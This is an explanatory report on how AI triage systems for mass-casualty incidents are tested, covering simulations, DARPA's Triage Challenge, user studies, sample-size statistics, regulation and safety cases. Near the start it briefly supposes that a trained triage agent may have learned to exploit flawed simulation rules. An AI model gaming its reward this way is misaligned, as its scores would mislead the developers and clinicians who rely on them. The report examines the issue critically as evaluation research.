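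The evidence is still narrow. The participants' 120 runs covered only two incidents, so we learn more from them about the users than about how the agent handles different events. The agent learned to maximize survival in simulated incidents, where patients live or die by rules that the designers chose. If those rules are wrong, the agent may have learned to exploit the mistake. The study also reports no runs with wrong triage tags, false hospital data or a failed network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated the system only on simulated data.

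### What audits of real incidents add

After a real incident, researchers can compare patients' triage tags with what hospitals later found. *Does START triage work?* (Kahn, Schultz and Miller, 2009) did this for a 2003 train crash. The researchers hypothesized that, for each colour, START would include at least 90% of the patients who belonged in that category (sensitivity) and exclude at least 90% of those who didn't (specificity).

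*A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review of START studies, reports that in a study of one crash, no category met both targets and START overtriaged many of the casualties. Its sensitivity for red was 100%, but the 95% interval ran from 16% to 100%, which is exactly what two correct tags out of two would give. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, another review, puts the number of injured people in the study at 148. A crash that large thus appears to have tested START on just two critical patients, and nobody could have known that number until the hospitals had examined everyone. At two per crash, it would take about 30 crashes without a miss to show that START undertriages fewer than 5% of critical patients.

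In *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity*, researchers applied START to the records of 105 patients from an earthquake in Taiwan and compared it with the scale that the emergency department had used. Of the 20 or so patients who were too ill to go home or who died, START wrongly predicted discharge for about nine and the hospital's scale for about 11. This audit had a similar problem in that it tested START's rules on completed records, not how people apply them in the aftermath of an earthquake.

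Audits can also miss errors. Frykberg and Tepas reported a mean undertriage rate of only 0.05% after bombings, but they measured it among casualties who were not hospitalized or evacuated. A critical patient who reached hospital after a fatal delay would therefore not count as undertriaged.

### Which failures researchers have seen in AI systems

Nobody appears to have published an audit of AI triage in a real mass-casualty incident, so most of the failures described here are inferences from arithmetic, human triage or fixed rules such as START.

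| Condition | Status for AI triage | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources | inferred | arithmetic and bombing data |
| Deteriorating patients | inferred | trial of Sieve and SwissPre |
| Missing inputs | observed in single patients | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini on headache |
| Corrupted inputs | inferred | noisy laboratory data, at most |
| Changed mix of injuries | inferred | differences between blast and other trauma |
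| Shared unusual cause | blind spot observed, mass failure inferred | ChatGPT Health on asthma; Heidelberg exercise |
| Overloaded staff and failed communications | inferred | Dallas and New Delhi |

Some of these inferences are more certain than others. The ambulance result follows from the numbers and applies to any system that flags too many people, with or without AI. A mass failure requires only a type of patient that the system reliably gets wrong and an event that produces many such patients. It is much harder to predict whether a language model would update a tag as a casualty deteriorates, but developers could test this with the kind of simulated patients that Stuby and colleagues used.

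## How simulated results compare with exercises, users and real patients

A system that triages written cases well can still do badly at a real scene, because someone has to find each casualty, take the measurements and act on the tag. Suppose software chooses the right tag 95% of the time when its inputs are correct, the inputs are correct for 90% of casualties, and crews follow the advice 80% of the time. Assume also that the steps are independent and that a failure at any of them leads to the wrong care. Then 68% of casualties get the right care (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80), and perfect software would raise that only to 72%.

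### What has to carry over

A simulated result holds in real use only if the inputs, including their gaps and errors, the users and the consequences are similar to the real ones. A trained tester enters symptoms differently from a frightened parent, and a medic in an exercise may accept a machine's triage tag more readily than one who could lose a patient if the tag is wrong.

There should also be evidence that systems that score higher in simulation score higher in real use. The best evidence would be scores for several systems in both settings. Hagiwara and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a correlation of 0.92 between scores on generated and human-written cases, but both sets were simulated. They tested only six models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. Even a perfect correlation would support using simulated scores only to rank systems.

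No such pairs of scores seem to exist for AI triage in mass-casualty incidents, so large exercises are the nearest substitute.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The DARPA Triage Challenge probably has the most elaborate of these exercises, in which drones and ground robots assess casualties from a distance. Researchers cannot study real disasters as they would laboratory experiments (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*), so DARPA built simulated ones.

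Teams at the first event had 20 to 30 minutes to assess every casualty from at least a metre away (DARPA, *Challenge Event 1*). DARPA (2024) lists that year's three courses, and DARPA (2025) describes the two that followed. The planned conditions in the table come from *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a slide presentation by Pamplin, the programme's manager.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 finals |
|---|---|---|---|
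| Incidents | plane crash, convoy ambush, battlefield | plane crash, night ambush | tornado, attack on a military base, attack on infrastructure |
| Casualties per course, as planned | 9 to 18 | 18 to 30 | up to 50 |
| Visibility | good daylight | darkness, smoke | varied light, smoke, rubble |
| Casualties' condition | fixed | improves or worsens | improves or worsens |
| Medics | none | separate demonstration | part of the competition |

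About 500 trained volunteers, selected from nearly 8,000 applicants, played the wounded in the finals, according to Infobae. They wore make-up wounds and fake blood, which the organisers warmed so that it would cool on the ground like real blood. The temperature matters because some of the robots carry thermal cameras.

Chest straps recorded each volunteer's heart and breathing rates, and trackers recorded their positions, so the reference answers for these measurements came from instruments instead of a panel's opinion. But the straps recorded the pulses of healthy people. UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the winning team's robots estimated heart rate from tiny changes in the colour of the face. Heavy blood loss reduces blood flow to the skin, so this signal may be weakest in the casualties who most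 need help.

The scoring in 2025 also counted a breathing rate as correct if it was within five breaths a minute of the true value. A robot could report 28 breaths a minute for a casualty who was taking 32 and get full credit, although that error would change the START tag from red to yellow.

### How the finals were scored

The finals began with four separate tests, called gates. DARPA's *systems competition* page describes them:

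- Finding casualties had a 15-minute limit. Earlier finds earned more points, and false alarms lost points.
- Rapid triage had a five-minute limit and tested whether the machines could identify severe injuries.
- Trauma assessment covered the type and place of each injury, the casualty's alertness and the priority for evacuation.
- Measuring heart and breathing rates was optional.

In the rapid triage test, DARPA told the teams where the casualties were, so a robot that was bad at searching could still do well at triage. A single score for the whole task would not have shown which step went wrong.

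The best teams then worked with medics on complete incidents. Their score combined five measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties treated before they "died" | 20% |
| Fast, accurate location | 25% |
| Fast, accurate initial triage | 25% |
| Correct priority for evacuation | 15% |
| Right casualties chosen for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

These measures account for scarcity and delay. But DARPA also gave a 15-point bonus to teams whose machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. If each measure runs from 0 to 100, as the gate scores do, the bonus counts as much as 60 points on initial triage. A team could therefore win with a worse undertriage rate than its rivals.

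### All the casualties, against about half

The finals took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. In the semi-final, robots worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenarios: a tornado at an open-air market by day and an attack on a military base by night. The tornado scenario had 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or wandered about asking for help. DARPA planned for the medics to enter five minutes after the robots started, with the robots' findings on a map.

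RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with drones and three robot dogs, won the $1.5 million grand prize. UA.News reports that the team and its medics found all the casualties, while medics working without robots found about half.

A shortage of time could plausibly explain this large difference. At the 159 seconds per casualty that physicians took in the Heidelberg exercise, two medics would need about 72 minutes to examine 54 people. They had only 25 minutes, and a map that shows where people are saves much of the time they would otherwise spend searching. But neither UA.News nor Infobae reports how many runs the medics made without robots, or how experienced they were.

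Finding a casualty is also different from giving the right tag. People make many errors in exercises (the Heidelberg physicians undertriaged at least 22% of their casualties), so a system could be far from perfect and still help. To find out whether RoboScout helps, we would need to compare the tags medics gave with and without it.

One result does bear on triage. RoboScout detected three casualties who seemed stable at first but were getting worse from simulated internal bleeding. This is some evidence that an AI system can track a patient whose condition is changing. UA.News does not say how many such casualties there were, so the result doesn't give an accuracy rate. The casualties were healthy volunteers, so the robots must have responded to signs that the organisers staged.

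The team also controlled the robots manually for almost 40% of each run, just under the limit for the autonomy bonus. The operators may have taken over at the hardest moments, in which case the robots alone could have missed many more people. A fire service that bought the same robots but lacked equally skilled operators should not expect the same result.

### How many events the finals supplied

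Herschbach (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, lists three scenarios: a military compound, the aftermath of a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure. Pamplin planned for four teams in the semi-final and two in the championship. If all four teams ran both semi-final scenarios and the two finalists ran the third, there were ten team runs, but they covered only three different events.

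For a failure that depends on the event as a whole, the sample size for RoboScout is therefore three at most. If none of the three events had such a failure, the upper bound on the share of similar events that would cause one would be 63%. Adding the five courses from 2024 and 2025 would lower the bound to 31%, but only if the system had stayed the same throughout. The events were also not a random sample of real disasters.

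Even 54 independent searches for people without a miss would leave an upper bound of 5.4% on the share missed. The searches were not fully independent, so the true bound is higher.

Focusing on RoboScout because it came first adds a further bias, since a winning team has usually had some luck as well as a good system. DART, which used only drones, had won the two earlier events and came second this time.

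In a few staged events with a short time limit, robots and their operators helped medics find many more casualties. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, who claimed after the finals to have "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams.

### From stage wounds to real trauma

Pamplin was more cautious than Winchell. He said the teams' models learned mainly from simulated conditions, so they still need testing on data from real trauma patients.

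Infobae reports that RoboScout trained its models on more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images of injured people. If most of those injuries were simulated with make-up, a model could learn to recognize make-up and then do well in a competition that also uses it. Testing on more casualties with make-up wounds would not reveal this flaw, because the training and test data would share it.

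DARPA's courses were also limited to seven injury patterns: brain injury, penetrating wounds, burns, respiratory distress, severe bleeding, amputation and multiple injuries. Chemical exposure was not among them, and RoboScout's developers are still adapting the system for chemical and biological injuries. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, a RoboScout engineer warns that robots will miss anything absent from their training data. The finals therefore provide almost no evidence about how well these systems would triage people hurt in a gas leak.

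DARPA used data from real patients in a parallel data competition. Teams received de-identified records from trauma patients, 6,061 of them by the second year, and had to predict who would need life-saving treatment. The data arrived as a stream, and teams had to make each prediction at least five minutes before the treatment.

Nine teams took part in 2025. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of patients in need whom the software flags and the share of other patients whom it does not flag. The table shows how many teams scored above 80%.

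| Treatment needed | Vital signs only | Full hospital record |
|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 0 | 1 |
| Help with airway or breathing | 0 | 1 |
| Neurological treatment | 2 | 3 |
| Damage control procedures | 0 | 2 |
| Chest decompression | 0 | 1 |
| Control of bleeding | 0 | 1 |

At a disaster scene, a system would usually have vital signs at best, and predictions from those alone were weak. Even 80% accuracy is less useful than it sounds. If 10 of 100 casualties need blood, software that is right about 80% of those who need it and 80% of those who don't will correctly flag 8 people, miss 2 and wrongly flag 18. This means 69% of the people it flags don't need blood.

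Neither competition combined real injuries with a real shortage of resources. These results are closer to real medicine than the robot courses are because the injuries were real, but they are less like a mass-casualty incident because the patients came to hospital in the ordinary way and received individual care.

### Trials of trust and equipment

Other military trials have studied the people who would use AI triage. DARPA's In the Moment programme investigates whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. British and American scientists ran trials with UK military medics in October 2025, according to the UK government news story *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*.

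The researchers first used desktop scenarios and virtual reality to learn how each participant made decisions, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim. An AI then produced the decisions of an imaginary lead medic, whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. The participants reviewed those decisions and said whether they would delegate to that medic.

The trials measured willingness to delegate, not clinical safety. The researchers deliberately chose dilemmas with no correct answer, so the trials could not measure undertriage. Participants learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. Their answers show how much they trusted a medic with similar or different priorities, which may differ from how much they would trust software.

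Willingness to delegate still affects safety, and can improve or reduce it. If people delegate more readily to a system whose judgments resemble their own, they may be least likely to notice the errors they and the system both make.

The US Army's 68th Theater Medical Command had medics try several biomedical sensors with predictive AI software in the field at Bemowo Piskie, Poland, from 9 to 11 May 2026. Planners wanted to know whether the devices gave useful information, whether they interfered with care and whether soldiers would trust them, according to EIN Presswire's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge*. Weather and rough ground can expose faults that a laboratory would not. The account reports soldiers' and planners' views instead of error rates, so the test is evidence about usability.

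RoboScout's rehearsal before the finals shows why impressions are a weak substitute for a comparison. Tucker (2026) describes a mock pile-up of 13 vehicles with two dozen casualties. Drones and robot dogs searched for ten minutes, then two medics used the resulting map to decide whom to reach first. One of them called the live pictures "game-changing" and said that one casualty, a manikin with a groin wound, would have died without immediate care. He may well be right, but no second pair of medics worked through the same scene without the map, so the rehearsal can't show what would have happened without it.

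### When members of the public ask the questions

The best evidence on users of consumer tools is a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and choose a level of care. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

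| | Model alone, on average | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group. The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it did not help users in conversation. A user can leave out an important symptom or miss the right suggestion among several.

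The drop was much smaller for the level of care, about 12 percentage points, partly because the models were not very good at triage to begin with. A high diagnosis score would have been a poor guide to triage performance even before users took part.

In this study, adding a conversation with a real person made the results worse, which is also relevant to OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT Health is built for conversation.

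Verily used simulated patients to test its symptom tool, but Bean and colleagues found that results with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with people. This is direct evidence against assuming that tools that perform better with simulated patients also perform better with people.

The study also has limits. Its participants were acting out a scenario, so they had no pain or fear, and no symptoms of their own to describe. It used only ten scenarios, so it provides little evidence of how the models handle other illnesses. All three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but their developers would have to show this with real users.

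### Evidence from real care

In real care, software usually advises a nurse who makes the final decision. Taylor and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) compared emergency care before and after triage nurses began to receive AI recommendations, and reported improvements in triage and patient flow.

This kind of study involves real patients, staff and consequences, so it avoids most of the doubts about simulation. But it measures the nurse and the software together. The results won't show a software error if the nurse overrules the bad recommendation, and they will include added harm if the nurse accepts it. The results might not hold where staff have less time to question the advice. A before-and-after comparison can also reflect the effects of other changes, such as new staff or a milder winter.

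Error rates also vary in real care. A 2026 review of AI triage in primary care found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. If both figures were shares of urgent patients, a clinic could expect to undertriage 2 to about 17 of every 100 urgent patients.

The figures may not be comparable, however. If a study reports that the software undertriaged 2% of all patients, and a tenth of those patients were urgent, then it undertriaged 20% of the urgent ones. That is worse than the 17.2% reported by a study that counts only urgent patients. Simulated and real results need the same denominator, reference answer and mix of patients before they can be compared.

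### Why ordinary use says little about mass-casualty incidents

A system in daily hospital use soon accumulates far more cases than any simulation. Suppose a hospital triages 100,000 patients a year for ten years and has one mass-casualty incident, with 60 casualties. The million patients would give a very precise estimate of the everyday error rate. But if the software undertriaged all 60 casualties, the overall undertriage rate would rise by only 0.006 percentage points, and nobody monitoring that rate would notice.

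The hospital has a sample of one for failures that affect a whole event. If the software got through that incident without such a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 95%, which is almost uninformative. Another million ordinary patients would not change the bound, because they arrive one at a time with varied problems and a bed is usually available.

Ordinary use shows how often the software goes down, how long staff take to enter data and how often they follow the advice. It also includes mild shortages of resources, such as on a crowded winter night. But ordinary use rarely involves dozens of people with the same unusual injury, or a scene where nobody can measure anything.

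Hospitals could learn more by pooling their incidents. If 100 hospitals each used the same version of the software in one mass-casualty incident, and none saw a mass failure, the upper bound on the chance of a mass failure per incident would be about 3%. But staff would have to keep the software running and save its recommendations during the incident, when both might seem less urgent than their other tasks.

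### Replaying past incidents

Hospitals and ambulance services hold records of incidents from before AI triage existed. To replay an incident, testers give the software each piece of information in the order responders recorded it and save the recommendation at every step. They must hold back everything that came later, such as a scan or the final diagnosis. They can then compare the recommendations with what the hospitals found.

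Replaying a real blast or crash preserves its combinations of injuries, the order in which patients arrived, and the gaps in the data, all of which designers struggle to invent. The test of START on records from the Taiwanese earthquake was a simple form of replay, though it used completed records.

The main limitation is that the record shows only what happened under the original decisions. Suppose a patient waited three hours and died, and the replay shows the software would have flagged her after ten minutes. We can't tell from the record whether earlier surgery would have saved her, or which other patient would have lost a place in the operating room. Testers could simulate what would have followed, but the simulated deaths would then depend on the designers' rules, as they do in MasTER.

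The records are also incomplete in ways that can mislead. They may leave out people who died at the scene or drove themselves to hospital. Crews tend to take more measurements from people who look ill, so the fact that a breathing rate was recorded can itself suggest that the patient looked ill. Records of past incidents rarely include the video and radar data that robots need, so replaying them can test only the robots' decision software.

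A language model's training data may contain accounts of a famous bombing, including who survived. To reduce this problem, testers can change names, dates and places, or choose incidents that the press barely covered.

A dozen replays of past incidents would not show that mass failures are rare, because each replay still counts as one event, but they could help show whether simulations can be trusted. Testers could simulate each incident without looking at the individual patients' records, then run several systems on both the simulation and the replay. If the systems made similar errors in both, that would be some reason to trust simulations of incidents that have never happened. If a system did well in the simulations but badly in the replays, testers could compare the two case by case to find what the simulations lacked.

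## How developers and regulators decide that testing is sufficient

A test can show that a triage system undertriages fewer than 5% of critical patients, but developers and regulators have to decide whether 5% is acceptable. The limit they choose largely determines how many cases the test needs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about five times as many critical cases, with no misses, as showing that it is below 5%.

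### Choosing an acceptable failure rate

The best-known limits come from the American College of Surgeons' Committee on Trauma, which sets standards for US trauma centres. It accepts undertriage of up to 5% and overtriage of about 25% to 35%. The overtriage limit is looser because overtriage usually does less harm.

Verily's team used these benchmarks for its symptom tool because it had no benchmarks that matched it more closely. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* states that there is no consensus on acceptable error rates for remote advice to adults without injuries. The team also considered published error rates and judged that some misses are unavoidable without examining the patient.

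The trauma benchmarks are easy to misapply because trauma centres often calculate error rates with different denominators from those used for triage software. Suppose crews see 1,000 injured people, 100 of them severely hurt, and the hospital calls its full trauma team for 90 of the severely hurt and 40 others. By the software definitions, it undertriages 10% of severe cases and overtriages 4% of the rest. The Cribari matrix, a common trauma worksheet, instead divides the 10 missed patients by the 870 people who did not get the full team, which gives 1.1%. It divides the 40 unnecessary calls by all 130 calls, which gives 31%. By the worksheet's figures, the hospital meets both benchmarks even though it missed 10% of severe cases.

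Verily's tool missed 6.9% of urgent cases, but it would score about 0.4% on the worksheet's measure if one in 20 of its users had an emergency. Developers who quote the 5% benchmark should therefore state its denominator.

Current human practice is another possible standard, but a fair comparison requires people and software to triage the same cases under the same conditions. If nurses and software both undertriage 5% of critical patients, a test needs about 5,900 critical cases for each to have an 80% chance of showing that the software is at most one percentage point worse. It needs fewer if both triage the same cases and tend to miss the same patients.

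The limit should also depend on how much harm each error does. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 emergencies a year would accept at most one extra death from triage errors. If 2% of undertriaged patients died because of the delay, it could accept 50 errors, or 5% of emergencies. If 20% died, it could accept only five, or 0.5%. A blocked airway therefore needs a stricter limit than a broken hip, even though START could give both patients a red tag.

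### Safety against delay

There are good reasons to demand more of software than of people. If a widely used model consistently misjudges one kind of case, the error affects patients at every hospital that uses it. Colleagues who all consult the same software may also catch fewer of one another's mistakes.

Testing takes time, and human triage errors continue to harm patients in the meantime. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 1,000 emergencies a year, and its nurses undertriage 10% of them. New software would probably undertriage 6%, but it might undertriage 15%, and two more years of testing would show which. Releasing it now would prevent 80 errors over those two years if the rate is 6% and add 100 if it is 15%. Early release would therefore reduce the expected number of errors only if the probability of the 6% rate is above about 56%.

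If monitoring exposed the bad case after three months, early release would add only about 13 errors, and the break-even probability would fall to 14%. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked whether it should make a similar trade for devices based on generative AI, accepting more uncertainty before release and relying more on monitoring afterwards. The trade is much less attractive for mass-casualty incidents, because the incident will be over before anyone can calculate an error rate.

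### A test plan for ten hazard classes

Suppose a developer identifies ten hazard classes, meaning kinds of critical casualty that its software might miss, such as blocked airways, hidden bleeding, burns, gas inhalation and late pregnancy. The developer wants to show that the software undertriages no more than 1% of the critical patients in each class.

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in each of ten classes, a developer needs 299 independent cases per class without a miss, or 2,990 in all. But each of the ten bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the classes are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To have 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, the developer can divide the 5% equally among the classes. Each class then needs 528 cases without a miss (the smallest n for which 0.99^n ≤ 0.005), or 5,280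 in all.

The number of cases needed per class depends on how the developer plans to use the results. If the software is released only when all ten classes pass, 299 cases per class are enough, because a system that misses more than 1% of gas victims, for example, has less than a 5% chance of passing the gas test. The developer needs 528 per class to publish ten separate bounds, or to release the software for whichever classes pass, because each class is then another chance to approve something unsafe.

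Almost any good system would fail under either plan. Software with a true undertriage rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the limit, has a 55% chance of passing one class of 299 cases (0.998²⁹⁹). Its chance of passing all ten classes is 0.25%, or about 1 in 39,000 if each class has 528 cases.

The solution is to use larger samples and allow a few misses. In 1,049 cases, a system that misses exactly 1% would average about 10.5 misses, and would have five or fewer only 5% of the time. A system that misses 0.2% would average about two, so it would usually stay within a limit of five. The table gives the chance that such a system passes all ten classes.

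| Misses allowed per class | Cases per class, each bound at 95% | Chance of passing all ten | Cases per class, all bounds together at 95% | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.25% | 528 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 773 | 48% | 1,094 | 14% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 81% | 1,411 | 50% |
| 8 | 1,441 | 97% | 1,853 | 87% |

The developer has to choose the number of permitted misses, and the number of cases that goes with it, before testing begins. A developer who plans for 299 cases with no misses, sees one miss, and then adds 174 cases to reach the 473 required when one miss is permitted gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true miss rate of 1% would then pass a class of cases almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

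The all-or-nothing plan needs 14,410 cases if it permits eight misses per class. With five physicians judging each case, that is 72,050 judgements. A developer could reduce the work by accepting a looser limit for the less dangerous classes.

*The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) required evidence that software for finding abnormalities on chest X-rays would detect at least 85% of abnormalities in ordinary images, 80% of critical findings and 70% of unusual ones. Assuming a true detection rate of 95%, this took about 68, 40 and 20 abnormal images respectively. These numbers are small because the minimum rates are low. The minimum was lower for critical findings than for ordinary images because critical findings are harder to detect, but a triage test should be strictest where a miss does the most harm.

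Even so, the small test revealed a serious problem, with sensitivity about 21 percentage points lower than the developer had reported and 43 points lower for critical findings. Forty cases can therefore be enough to reject a bad system, although showing that a system is good takes far more.

### A separate count for event scenarios

The 14,410 cases don't measure failures that arise from an incident as a whole, so the plan also needs event scenarios. The developer first has to define a failed event, for example one in which the software undertriages more than a fifth of the critical casualties, or in which its overtriage keeps critical casualties out of the first ambulances.

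To support a claim that a system fails on no more than 5% of events, a test needs 59 independent events without a failure. A system that fails on 1% of events would pass that test only 55% of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 153 events raises its chance of passing to 93%.

Live exercises take too long to plan, so most of the events would have to run on a computer, with a few live exercises to check what the simulation leaves out. If one program generates all 153 events, an error in its assumptions about how casualties deteriorate or how quickly ambulances return could affect every event. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives.

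### What the rules require in late 2026

Neither the FDA's main guidance nor European law fixes a number of test cases for triage software.

In the United States, the first issue is whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance reissued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that software must meet to not count as a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional review the basis for its recommendation.

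Triage systems usually fail at least one of these criteria. Robots that measure a pulse fail because they analyse signals, and symptom checkers fail because they advise patients instead of professionals. Software for emergencies fails the last criterion because, in the FDA's view, someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. The agency's examples of devices include an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The guidance defines what counts as a device but does not cover how much testing a device needs, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software.

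FDA's separate guidance on simulation evidence, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), recommends that the evidence for a model's credibility match the risk of relying on it. The guidance covers models built from physics or known biological mechanisms, so it could apply to the physiological model behind Stuby and colleagues' deteriorating fire victims, but not to patients written by a language model.

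Other FDA guidance on evidence is still in draft or has been withdrawn. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, and as of spring 2026 the agency still planned to finalize the guidance, according to MedTech Dive. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports.

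In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The agency proposes assessing them somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, because nobody can test every possible input. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. Developers would first test a device's knowledge, safety behaviour and communication without patients, then confirm the results under real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA also asks how to weigh undertriage against overtriage. The paper sets no requirements, and the FDA has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

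The evidence behind authorized devices varies widely. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a study of 903 FDA-authorized AI devices. About half had reported clinical performance studies, and the developers of a quarter stated that none had been done.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also leaves it to the manufacturer to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence, which an independent assessor called a notified body then reviews. The class of decision-support software depends on the worst harm that a decision based on it could cause. If that harm is death, the software belongs in class III, which has the strictest requirements.

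The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use. Developers must test such systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act does not set the thresholds. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and a triage system can fall into both categories.

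### Test results within a safety case

When the law asks a manufacturer to justify its evidence, one way to do so is a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building one around a learned model. It has six stages, which for triage software might look like this:

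1. Scope: the developer describes where the software will work and what harm it could cause, such as leaving a critical casualty to wait.
2. Requirements: that harm becomes a measurable target, such as undertriage of no more than 1% in each hazard class.
3. Data: the developer shows that the training and test cases are relevant, accurate and complete enough for the target.
4. Learning: the developer explains the choice of model and how its designers trained or adapted it.
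5. Verification: independent testers check the model against the requirements, using cases that its developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: the developer shows that the model still meets the requirements inside the whole system, with real sensors, users and network faults.

The ten-class test belongs to the fifth stage, and it can't make up for a weakness in another stage. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the test's statistical bound but only 80% confident that the simulated casualties resemble real ones. Confidence in the overall claim can't exceed 80%, and is 76% if the two doubts are independent. Running ten times as many cases might raise the 95% to nearly 100%, but it wouldn't change the 80%. The developer would gain more by replaying past incidents.

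A safety case can also become one-sided, because the people who write it usually want to release the system. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers assumed the aircraft was already safe. A triage developer can reduce this risk by hiring an outside team to look for the weakest step in its safety case.

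### Measures that reduce what testing must prove

A developer can also limit what the software does, or add protection around it, to reduce what they must prove through testing. These measures help on an ordinary day, but each has a weakness in a mass-casualty incident.

Restricting use is the simplest option. If the software does not triage children, pregnant patients or people who cannot speak, the plan drops from ten classes to seven and needs 4,323 fewer cases. But any of these people may be in a collapsed building, and after a school bus crash, staff who had planned on using the software would have to triage nearly everyone by hand.

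Software can also check whether a patient resembles those in the AI's training data. Paragon Health Institute proposes this for medical images. If the check flags an image as unusual, the physician can avoid the AI, get a second check or treat its answer with less confidence. At a disaster scene, the check might flag all 60 patients, and nobody would have time for any of those options. It could also miss the effects of a gas leak when forty people walk in with mild coughs, because each looks like an ordinary patient and only their number is unusual.

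A fixed rule can act as a fallback. Suppose the software misses 1% of critical patients and a rule such as modified START misses 8%, roughly its miss rate when compared with expert opinion. If patients get a red tag whenever either one rates them red, and the errors of the two are independent, the combination misses 0.08% of critical patients. But the rate stays at 1% if the rule also misses every patient the software misses. Both could miss gas victims who can still walk, for example. The combination also produces more red tags, which matters when ambulances are scarce.

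Human review has a similar problem with shared errors, and it weakens under pressure. The FDA warns that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially when they must act urgently. If a reviewer normally corrects 80% of the software's mistakes, a 1% undertriage rate falls to 0.2%, but it falls only to 0.7% if the reviewer corrects 30% during an incident. The University of York recommends that clinicians keep practising their core skills, learn the limits of the AI and have a way to override it. Developers should measure how many errors reviewers catch in a crowded exercise before relying on human review in a safety case.

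Staged release begins with low-risk uses, as the University of York recommends. The software might first run without anyone acting on its advice, then advise staff in one department, then several. This can reveal problems with data entry and unusual patients before those problems cause much harm. But a hospital that averages one mass-casualty incident every ten years has only about a 5% chance of having one during a six-month trial, so the final stage will usually begin without evidence of how the software performs in one.

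Monitoring after release compares triage decisions with what clinicians later find. During an incident, those findings arrive after the ambulances have left. Patterns in the software's output could trigger an earlier alert, for example when 20 people in an hour have the same symptoms and the same green tag. Staff could then re-examine a few of those patients while there was still time, although the pattern alone would not show that the tags were wrong.

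A developer can multiply the benefits of several measures together only if the measures fail independently. A single incident can break that assumption by overloading the reviewer, disconnecting the monitoring and bringing in unfamiliar patients at the same time.

### Retesting after an update

An update weakens the evidence from earlier tests because engineers can't isolate its effects in a learned model as they can in an ordinary program. Further training changes parameters that can affect every answer, so a model that improves on burns may make new errors on head injuries. The overall undertriage rate can hide these errors. If the old version undertriaged 10 of 1,000 critical patients and the new version undertriages 10 different ones, the rate is the same, but the update has put at risk ten patients whom the old version triaged correctly.

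A paired test finds errors that an update introduces. Testers run the old and updated versions on the same new critical cases and count those that the old version triaged correctly but the updated one undertriages. If there are none in 598 independent cases, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the update adds such errors for no more than 0.5% of critical patients. Testing ten hazard classes separately to this standard takes 5,980 cases.

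Comparing a new version with the old one on the same cases requires at least as many cases as a full test with no misses, but far less work from physicians. A new error can occur only where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 3% of cases, physicians have to judge about 180 cases instead of 5,980. The comparison misses errors that both versions make, so it still relies on the evidence for the old version.

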